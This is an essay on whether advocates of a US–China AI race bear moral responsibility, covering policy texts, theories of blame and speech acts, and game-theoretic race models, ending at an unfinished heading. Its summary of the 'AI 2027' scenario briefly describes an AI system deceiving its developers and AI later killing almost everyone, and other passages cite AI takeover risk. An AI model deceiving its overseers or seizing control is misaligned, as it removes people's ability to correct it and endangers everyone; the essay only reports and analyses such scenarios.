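# Moral responsibility for promoting a US–China AI race

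## The AI race with China and the people who urged it

"The AI race" is the common American name for the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. Companies, laboratories and armed forces in the two countries do compete for customers, researchers, chips and military uses, but the phrase also implies that the competition has a finish and that one of the two countries will win. The "race framing" is the presentation of AI development as such a contest. American officials, executives and essayists have used it since about 2017, and some have also urged the United States to move faster. A "race advocate" is a person or organization that publicly urges this, not one that only reports or predicts competition.

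Critics hold advocates of the race responsible for making the competition faster and more dangerous. The advocates answer that the competition already existed and that losing it to an authoritarian state would be worse. Judging between these positions requires a record of what the advocates wrote and asked for, and some account of how a person can be responsible for what other people then do.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people, or better, on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A race to build either one matters more than ordinary industrial and military rivalry, such as competition over translation software or drones, because some writers expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently.

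### The texts, from 2017 to 2025

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, for some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be the world's "primary" or "major" centre of AI innovation, depending on the translation, by 2030. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, interpreted the plan at a conference in Washington as meaning that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He used the plan's dates, but he described general superiority over the United States by 2025, while the plan's goal for that year covered only some technologies and applications.

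Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. In their final report in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and they wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also wanted the US government to seek pledges from China and Russia that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

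AGI became central to the case for racing China in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese espionage and the largest computing clusters to be on American or allied soil. He also expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He wanted a lead partly for safety, arguing that a country well ahead could slow down at the dangerous moment without losing its lead.

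Four months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and government, but in the part on peace he proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", by building up quickly and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined it.

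On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a national crash programme to reach AGI. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and had contracts with the Pentagon. His one-sentence message was "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war."

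The White House published its own plan that July, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The administration wanted fewer regulations on AI, faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems to allies and tighter controls on adversaries' access to chips.

Within eight years, the framing went from one executive's interpretation of a Chinese document to the first sentence of an American policy. The order of events does not prove that the earlier texts caused the later ones. Officials may have had their own reasons for the Action Plan, and some of them may never have read Aschenbrenner's essays. The requests also differ enough that each needs its own moral judgement. Schmidt's commission wanted research money and military readiness, Amodei wanted a temporary lead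 for a coalition, and Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy and a margin for safety. Only the USCC asked Congress to establish a national programme dedicated to racing to AGI.

The framing remained in use after these texts. Flynn (2026) testified in June to the Senate Banking Committee on behalf of ITI, a trade association of 80 technology companies, about what would ensure that "America wins the global AI race". At least one author in the chronology has since changed his emphasis. Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling on the industry to slow its development of AI systems, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

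### The Manhattan Project recommendation

The USCC's request was the most official and most specific of the early calls for AGI. Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor the national security implications of trade with China and report on them every year. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Mike Kuiken said that Congress was about to approve normal trade relations with China and wanted someone to keep watch on both China and the executive branch. The commissioners usually hold six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publish a report with recommendations. They can advise Congress but cannot spend money or make law.

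In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the third chapter of its annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and ...". The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

For AGI the Commission gave what it presented as the general definition: systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". It then added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves do not fit together well. A system that only equals ordinary human ability meets the first, while the second demands something better than the best person alive at everything, which is close to superintelligence. A reader in Congress could not tell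 from this which of the two the programme was supposed to build, though the cost and the danger would differ greatly. (The trade publication MeriTalk, in its account of the report, quoted the verb as "usurp" where the chapter has "surpass".)

Two specific actions followed. The first was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time. Multiyear authority would have let the government commit to large purchases well in advance, at a speed and scale that suited the aim of American leadership in AGI.

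The second was a "DX Rating" for items in what the Commission called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, under which the government can require suppliers to fill its orders before other customers'. The system has two grades, and suppliers must fill a DO order before any ordinary commercial order, and a DX order before both. If the secretary of defense had assigned the DX rating, a maker of chips or power equipment with more orders than it could fill at once would have had to fill the AGI project's orders first.

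Those are fairly ordinary purchasing tools compared with the name at the top of the recommendation. The recommendation contains no budget figure, deadline or safety condition. The Commission also didn't explain in the recommendation why it believed that China was racing for AGI, and it found in the same chapter that the United States was ahead in AI models and total computing power.

The recommendation to fund AGI comes first of the six in its chapter. MeriTalk, which counted 32 in the whole report, and The Washington Times (2024) both called it the top recommendation. This placement matters for the Commission's responsibility because putting one request first among 32 invites Congress and the press to treat it as the most urgent, and the newspapers did lead with it.

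### What the Commission asked for in 2025 and 2026

The Commission published its next report a year later, on 18 November 2025. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contains 28 items, and none of the public ones repeats or withdraws the earlier call for an AGI programme.

Item 8 on the list only refers readers to a classified annex on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". USCC's *Recommendations*, the Commission's online register, places this item second among the ten key recommendations of 2025. The subject is broad enough to include AGI, so the commissioners may have repeated their request there, but they may equally have written about chips or something else.

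In the open text, the language of racing had moved from AI to quantum computing. The Commission asked for a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, covering quantum computers for code-breaking, drug discovery and materials science. It wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with quantum. The Commission's requests on AI were narrower. It wanted tracking technology in advanced chips, and it wanted Chinese customers to rent powerful chips through the cloud instead of buying them. It also proposed a task force on robots and other autonomous systems.

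During 2026 the Commission's picture of the contest became more complicated. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for its research working group, described China as having gone "all in" on open-source AI, with cheap models that spread quickly and improve through use. The Commission concluded in a press release that the two countries "are pursuing fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single race to AGI, though a country can spread cheap models abroad and pursue AGI as well.

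USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), dated 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, counts 30 recommendations, ten of them key. The AI recommendations it describes are defensive. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorisation before use in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that their sales do not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme, but it could easily have left one out.

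The Commission made the request publicly in 2024, at the top of its list, and did not repeat it in its public recommendations in 2025. It seems not to have repeated it in 2026 either, though the evidence is thinner. Dropping a recommendation is different from retracting it, however, and nothing in the 2025 list would have told a member of Congress who took up the idea in 2024 that the Commission had changed its mind.

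### Responsibility, blame and two kinds of defence

"Responsible" has several meanings in ordinary English. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for his ship's safety, meaning that it was his job. He got drunk and lost the ship. He claimed that a storm was responsible for the loss, meaning that it had caused it. The court still held him responsible, meaning that he deserved blame and punishment. These last two meanings differ because a storm can cause a loss without deserving blame for it.

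Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, whether or not they are to blame. China's State Council has some causal responsibility for the American reaction to its 2017 plan, but that leaves open whether publishing an industrial policy was wrong. Race advocates are likewise causally responsible if their advocacy made the race start sooner, run faster or proceed with fewer precautions. Historians and political scientists can investigate whether it did without taking a moral view. If the race turns out to be good, the advocates would deserve credit for the same contribution.

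A person deserves blame for an act only if the act was wrong, they had control over it, and they either knew what they were doing or were at fault for not knowing. The last two conditions go back to Aristotle, who exempted acts done under compulsion or in ignorance from blame in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

Control is fairly easy to establish for Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Wang, who wrote under their own names and could have written otherwise. The USCC had slightly less freedom, because the law obliges it to report every year and to offer recommendations "where appropriate". Its members had to address China, but they could have left out the Manhattan Project. Price's *Opening Statement* (2025) described the 2025 report as "once again" unanimous, which implies that the 2024 report was too. But a member can vote for a report while disliking one item in it, so the vote alone does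 not show how much each of them wanted the AGI programme.

The knowledge condition is harder to apply, because ignorance excuses some people and not others. In her paper "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He did not know the danger, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. If he is to blame, it is because of that earlier failure. Smith thought it a real puzzle how much of the blame then passes to the later act of giving the oxygen. The equivalent questions for a race advocate are whether they looked for evidence about the rival and considered how the rival would react to their proposals.

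On the second point, the USCC's own chapter described China's techno-nationalism as "often rooted in fear of being dominated by technologically superior foreign powers". Its example was Project 596, the programme behind China's first atomic bomb in 1964. It also noted that in March 2023 the State Council had cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance. Commissioners who approved that chapter had grounds to expect that an openly declared American crash programme would alarm Beijing. This does not show that they did expect it, or that the alarm would have changed what China did.

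J. L. Austin's "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) distinguishes two defenses against blame. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies the first condition above, that it was wrong. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong, or at least unfortunate, but denies full responsibility by disputing the control or knowledge condition. A commissioner who argues that the United States had to reach AGI before China is offering a justification. One who says that the intelligence on China looked solid at the time but turned out to be mistaken is offering an excuse.

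The most common defence is that the race would have happened anyway. This is a claim that the advocates didn't cause the race, or at least made no difference to it, rather than a justification or an excuse, and it could be true even of an advocate who gave reckless advice. The distinction between justifications and excuses matters in practice. Better evidence about China's intentions might defeat a justification but not an excuse, since a person can be wrong about a rival without having been careless.

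### Responsible for what, to whom and how much

An advocate might be responsible for making a false or careless statement, whatever came of it. The advocate might also be responsible for the policies that officials then adopted, the faster and less cautious race that those policies produced, or the harm that resulted. Each later step involves more decisions by other people, which makes the advocate's contribution harder to prove. The worst outcomes that critics fear, a war between the two powers or a catastrophe from an AI system that nobody can control, have not happened, so advocates could be blamed only for raising the risk of them. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has likewise wronged the people he put at risk, even if most of us would judge him more harshly had he killed one of them.

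The USCC formally answers to Congress, and a private essayist answers to nobody. Morally, both owe an answer to a wider group, because the risks of a race between two large powers extend beyond their borders. Advocates usually argue from the interests of the United States or of the democracies. Such an argument might satisfy an American voter and still give a farmer in Brazil or a student in Chengdu no reason to accept the added danger.

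How responsible an advocate is depends on how much the advocacy contributed, how visible the danger was, how easily the advocate could have checked the facts, and what position they spoke from. Aschenbrenner and the USCC used nearly the same words but spoke from different positions. Aschenbrenner had readers but held no office. The USCC had a legal mandate, a staff, the power to hold hearings and the attention of Congress, which it advised, so more people were entitled to rely on its judgement and it had better means of getting that judgement right.

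## Describing a race and promoting one

In November 2024 the USCC recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program." In April 2026 Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, used the same phrase in testimony to a House committee to describe what he believed China was already doing: building a chip industry that could survive American export controls. Chan's statement would be false if he was wrong about China, whereas the USCC's recommendation could be a bad idea but not false, because it was a request.

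### Assertions and directives

J. L. Austin gave the classic account of this difference in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Someone who says something usually also performs an act, such as warning, ordering or promising. Austin separated that act from its effect on the audience, such as alarming or persuading them. John Searle sorted the acts into five classes in "A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts" (1975), and two of them matter for race advocates. An assertion commits the speaker to the truth of a claim. A directive, which can be a recommendation or a plea as well as an order, is an attempt to get the hearer to do something.

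Searle borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record. An assertion is like the detective's list, which ought to fit the world, while a directive is like the shopper's, because its author wants the world to fit it.

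An author describes a race by saying or predicting that it exists, who is in it and how it is going, and promotes one by trying to get someone to enter it or run faster. Promotion therefore depends on what the author tries to do. If a careful description of Chinese AI alarms a senator into voting for a crash programme, the analyst who wrote it has some causal responsibility for the vote but did not promote the race.

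One sentence can be both an assertion and a directive. In another of Anscombe's examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." The sentence informs the patient and gives the nurse an order. Searle called the hidden request in such cases an indirect speech act, and these are common in the AI debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, in which he warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Grammatically this is a prediction, but Zuckerberg was speaking to people who could regulate his company, and they would probably have understood it as a request not to impose such restrictions.

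### Four tests

Since grammar doesn't settle the matter, four questions can help to decide whether an author is promoting a race.

1. Does the author recommend racing?
2. Does the author present racing as the only option?
3. Does the author leave out alternatives that he or she knows about?
4. Is the author addressing people who can act?

A yes to the first question is enough by itself. The second and third are meant to catch promotion written as description. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reviews writers who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. Some hope a coalition of democracies will get there first but aren't confident it will, so they treat building a lead as a step that "must be taken to maximize the chances of success". A reader who accepts this is left with only one option, building a lead, even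 if nobody has told them to do it. Omitting an alternative is weaker evidence of promotion, since every author leaves something out. It counts for more when the author clearly knew of the alternative and it was relevant to the choice.

The fourth question comes from Searle's account of requests, in which a request is defective if the hearer can't do what the speaker wants. It can't identify promotion on its own, because neutral analysts also address people who can act, such as when they testify to Congress. It is more useful for judging how seriously to take a directive once the other questions have identified one.

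People use the word "race" for opposite purposes, so none of the questions is about whether an author uses it. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that myths were leading policymakers onto "a losing path" and offered to correct them. This testimony promotes a race by any of these standards. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, also has "race" in its title, but it considers whether the race itself is the greatest danger and proposes new forms of governance, such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

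### The tests on hard cases

The USCC asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to" racing, so racing was part of what it recommended. The phrase "racing to and acquiring" AGI therefore does more than acknowledge a race that was already under way, as a defender of the USCC might argue it does. By contrast, elsewhere in the same chapter the USCC used the phrase "the race for superior AI across industries" descriptively, to explain that a country needs advanced chips, computing power, algorithms and data.

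The recommendation offers Congress no alternative to racing, although the commissioners knew of one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) mentions that Washington and Beijing had agreed in late 2023 to pursue limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI. The commissioners thought China had not changed its behaviour since. They could have used this to argue for racing instead of talking, but the recommendation does not include that argument, so legislators would have had to connect the two passages themselves.

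The Commission also addressed people who could act, sending its covering letter to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. According to the letter, all 12 members voted for the report and agreed on ten recommendations as the most important for Congress to act on. The AGI programme is first. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the US was the only superpower with a government commission calling for "a militarized race to build superintelligent AI". He was right that the Commission was calling for a race, though "superintelligent" fits only the second half of its muddled definition, and "militarized" is a strong word for a purchasing priority that the defense secretary would have assigned.

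*Situational Awareness* is harder to classify because so much of it is forecasting. Aschenbrenner subtitled it "The Decade Ahead" and spent most of it extrapolating trends in computing power and algorithms. Passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, such as the claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", are assertions that readers can judge as such. By the end, however, he is giving instructions. One tenet of his position, which he calls "AGI realism", is that America must lead. His forecast that the government will take over AGI development works rather like the doctor's remark to the patient, because the few readers who work in the White House learn from it what they are supposed to do, while most readers learn what to expect.

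Aschenbrenner handled alternatives better than the Commission did. He raised the idea of an international safety treaty but dismissed it as fanciful, and he wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. His readers at least learn that another option exists and why he rejects it. He also wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes in the race to AGI", which implies that he was urging the United States to race before, by his own account, its main rival had properly started.

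"AI 2027" has the strongest claim to be pure description. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published it with Scott Alexander and three other co-authors in April 2025. It is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company is slightly ahead of a Chinese rival that has stolen one of its models. The company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. In one ending, an oversight committee decides to carry on because China is close behind, and AI later kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy and stated that they were not recommending anything.

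The scenario passes the first test easily, but the second less comfortably. In the other ending, the Americans slow down long enough to build a system they can trust, and they still reach superintelligence first. The two governments don't agree to stop before that point in either ending. A reader could finish it believing that the best available outcome is to win the race a little more carefully. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read the work. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. We can't tell how much the scenario contributed to that answer, and he could easily have reached it without reading the scenario. Still, a reader with the power to act finished a warning about racing with his main reason for racing intact.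 Austin's terms distinguish the warning that Kokotajlo and his co-authors issued from its effect on any particular reader.

Two of the advocates from the previous section, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in March 2025, six weeks after Wang's advertisement about the "AI war". They opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that the data centres would be too large to hide and that China would see a threat and respond with theft or sabotage. They proposed relying instead on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters the others from seeking dominance by being ready to sabotage their AI projects.

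Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also considered a moratorium and a hands-off policy before rejecting both, so they do well on the second and third tests. The difficulty is in their assumptions. They claimed that mutual sabotage already describes the position of the AI powers, but they also advised governments on how to keep it stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities. They thus presented the same idea as both a fact and a policy, and evidence that states don't behave this way would count against the factual claim but not necessarily against the policy. They also compared the power of a country that alone had superintelligence to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs, in a line that Amadori and colleagues quote. Belief in an advantage that large would tempt a government to race. And they urged the United States to make more AI chips at home and to bring AI into its armed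 forces. They therefore opposed a race to superintelligence while promoting one in chips and military AI, and it would be unfair to call them "race advocates" without saying which race is meant.

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI and that China was "running several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. But by the first test, he was also promoting something. His recommendations, under the heading "How America Can Win in AI", included faster permits for power supply, incentives for open models and more computing power for universities. He also wanted to keep strong export controls on advanced chips, while warning that they had pushed China to develop its own.

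Chan used "winning" in an unusual sense. He expected the winner to be whoever best turned AI into "broad-based economic and societal gains", which one country can do without stopping another from doing the same. He also wanted both governments to consider common safety protocols, which would be odd if he thought one country had to defeat the other. At the same hearing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called it "essential for the United States to maintain a decisive lead". As a witness before that committee, Chan may have had little choice but to talk about winning, but he used the term to argue for a different policy.

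### Whether "race" can be a neutral word

The tests assume that an author can describe a race without promoting it. One objection is that this is impossible because the word "race" already implies what a country should do. A race has a finish line and one winner, and a runner who slows down loses. Once legislators believe that their country is in a race, nobody needs to tell them to speed up. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the same hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". On this view, his statement had the same effect as Moolenaar's demand for a lead.

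Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were the first to examine this worry carefully, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They separated the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance and makes conflict more likely. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is seriously racing, because it makes cooperation and patient thinking about AI harder and might help start one.

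A small example of the first kind of harm comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the New America think tank, who was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening sentence, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That sentence is an assertion, and its effect in Shanghai did not depend on whether any American laboratory had cut corners. One person's remark can't establish how widespread the effect was, but it shows that someone who describes a race may bear some responsibility for the harm that follows.

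Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to frame what they called "the rush to develop powerful AI". "Rush" conveys hurry without implying an opponent. Writers therefore have alternatives to "race", and it is fair to ask those who use it why they chose it.

The objection is too broad, however, because not every use of the word "race" is a recommendation. People usually say "arms race" with regret, and people who warn of a race to the bottom don't want one. The word implies that slowing down puts a runner at a disadvantage, but not that the prize is worth having or that the runners could never agree to stop.

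Calling a contest a "race" adds the claim that it has one finish and one winner, which may be true of some contests and false of others. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, but treats the competition among other countries as a separate race. Luong's paper for the USCC's research group refers to a "race to a global user base". Two countries can divide a user base, as they divide the market for cars, so "race" is a much looser metaphor there than it would be for a weapon that disarms everyone else.

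The opposite mistake is to keep quiet about competition for fear of encouraging it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including competition between research groups for scarce talent and China's announced ambition to lead. By 2026, Chan had told Congress that China's best models were several months or more behind the American ones, and that Chinese firms supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, in a market where Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. An official who heard the case for slowing American laboratories without these facts would misjudge the downsides. An adviser who left them out to steer the official away from racing would also fail the third test.

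This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it does less for race advocates than they might hope.

It justifies telling Congress who is competing, over what, and how far ahead the leader is. Figures like Chan's do this better than the word "race" because anyone can check them and they leave open whether the country should try to win.

### A difference in kind, with mixed texts

Describing a race and urging one are different kinds of act, because a description need only be accurate, while a call to race must also be right that racing is worthwhile. Even a complete and accurate description gives no reason to race without some judgement about what winning is worth and what racing would risk.

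Most texts both describe a race and promote one, in different proportions. "AI 2027" is nearly all description, while the USCC's recommendation is nearly all a call for action. Aschenbrenner's text is much closer to the Commission's than its subtitle suggests. An author can make a text promote a race more without changing any factual claim, by cutting a paragraph about treaties or by sending the text to the Speaker of the House.

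The difference in kind matters more for blame. An author who only describes a race owes readers accuracy and some care over words that could do harm by themselves, while one who promotes a race also owes them a defence of it. Chan could answer most criticism of his account of China by producing his sources. Even if the Commission proved every factual claim in its chapter, it would still have to explain why acquiring AGI quickly was worth the danger.

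## How talk of a race can bring one about

An author who urged a race is to blame for the race itself only if the urging helped cause it. Critics of the race advocates often call this a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a phrase Transformer applies to the American story of an AGI race with China. The process has several steps, any of which can fail: a text has to change what officials believe about the rival, the belief has to change what they do, and the rival has to respond.

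### False beliefs that come true

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the pattern in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948). In his main example, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is about to fail. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the bank does fail. The rumour was false at first, but depositors made it true by acting on it. Merton thought war could start the same way. Two nations believe war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stocks of arms grow, and the expectation of war helps to produce it.

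Merton also saw why such mistakes are hard to correct. Whoever started the rumour can point to the bank's closed doors as proof that it was true from the start. A race advocate whose warnings alarmed Beijing into a crash programme could likewise cite the programme as vindication. So evidence that China raced after the warnings would not show that they were accurate when they were made.

States can fall into an arms race without any false rumour, through what John Herz in 1950 called the security dilemma. One state arms to defend itself, its neighbour can't be sure of the motive and arms too, and the first state ends up no safer. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when offensive weapons look like defensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. AI meets the first condition. Vaynman and Volpe argue in the Perry World House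 collection that its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical, so verifying a treaty would require intrusive inspection of military and economic secrets. An American AGI programme with purely defensive aims could look to Beijing just like one intended for domination.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to AGI and holding back. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each country values each outcome, with the American value first.

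| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The second name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave and catch a hare. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But a country that holds back while the other races gets nothing, so each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

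Let *p* be the probability that American officials assign to China racing. Holding back is worth 4 if China also holds back and 0 if it races, so its expected value is 4(1 − *p*). Racing is worth 3 if China holds back and 2 if it races, so its expected value is 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third, and racing is the better choice when *p* is higher.

Officials who start with a *p* of 0.25 hold back, because holding back is worth 3 to them and racing 2.75. If a report then persuades them that *p* is 0.4, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race, although China has done nothing different.

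China's leaders can do the same calculation. Once they see an American crash programme, they will be nearly certain that the United States is racing, and they will race as well, because 2 is better than 0. Both countries end up with 2 instead of 4, and the report's warning about China comes true.

Talk of a race can also influence China directly, because Chinese officials can read American reports. When a commission that advises Congress calls for a race to AGI, its recommendation is evidence of what the United States might do. It could raise Beijing's estimate of the likelihood that the United States will race before Congress has spent anything.

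However, most changes of belief in this example don't change what officials do. Moving *p* from 0.05 to 0.2 leaves them holding back, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves them racing. A great deal of alarming writing could have no effect if officials were calm or had already decided to race, while a short memo could change their decision if they were close to the threshold. Nobody has measured how close they were in 2024.

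An author can also shift the threshold without making any claim about what China will do. If officials come to value holding back alone at −2 instead of 0, the threshold falls from one third to one fifth. It falls by the same amount if they come to value racing alone at 3.5 instead of 3. Either change would make the officials with a *p* of 0.25 race. Aschenbrenner's warning that the free world's survival is at stake encourages the first change, and promises of a decisive strategic advantage encourage the second. Warnings that the winner might lose control of its own AI raise the threshold.

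### If racing pays whatever the rival does

In a prisoner's dilemma, talk about the rival makes no difference. The example becomes one if the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 5 − 3*p* and holding back is worth 4 − 4*p*. The difference, 1 + *p*, is positive for every *p*, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

If the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma, advocates who exaggerated China's intentions have a good defence, because the United States would have raced whatever it believed about China. The defence is weaker for advocates who exaggerated the prize. If officials thought that racing alone was worth 3, reading that it was worth 5 would turn their assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

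The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lists Aschenbrenner among those who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It quotes his argument that any arms control agreement near the arrival of superintelligence would be very unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other would. He pointed to the poor record of treaties on climate change, which he thought a much easier problem. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, a commentator who is much less worried about AI safety. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that had held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

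*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, is the most careful treatment, though its conclusion is less definite than its title. It models two countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, representing catastrophes such as an uncontrolled system or a war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

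Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game like the one in the table, where mutual caution is stable once both expect it. For instance, if A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces a coordination game.

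*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gets a similar result from a simpler model. The winner takes from the loser, but if the winner loses control of its AI, both face catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the prisoner's dilemma disappears once the chance of losing control passes 10 per cent. Ash's 50 per cent would be right only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good. The essay cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. One commenter objected that leaders might value victory much more than the model assumes if they expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also concluded that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the contest could create conditions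 for cooperation.

Whether the US and China face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the prize and the danger are, which advocates and critics debate in public. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too. In a repeated version, countries choose again each round and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. When the gain from being first exceeds the shared loss, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and caution brings higher returns while they wait. A forecast of AGI by 2027 could therefore make restraint harder, even if its author never mentioned China.

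Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that both governments have the same information and see the risks and benefits alike. It therefore can't account for a text that alarms Washington but not Beijing, or the reverse. They list differing perceptions as something future work could add.

### Three harms from a race

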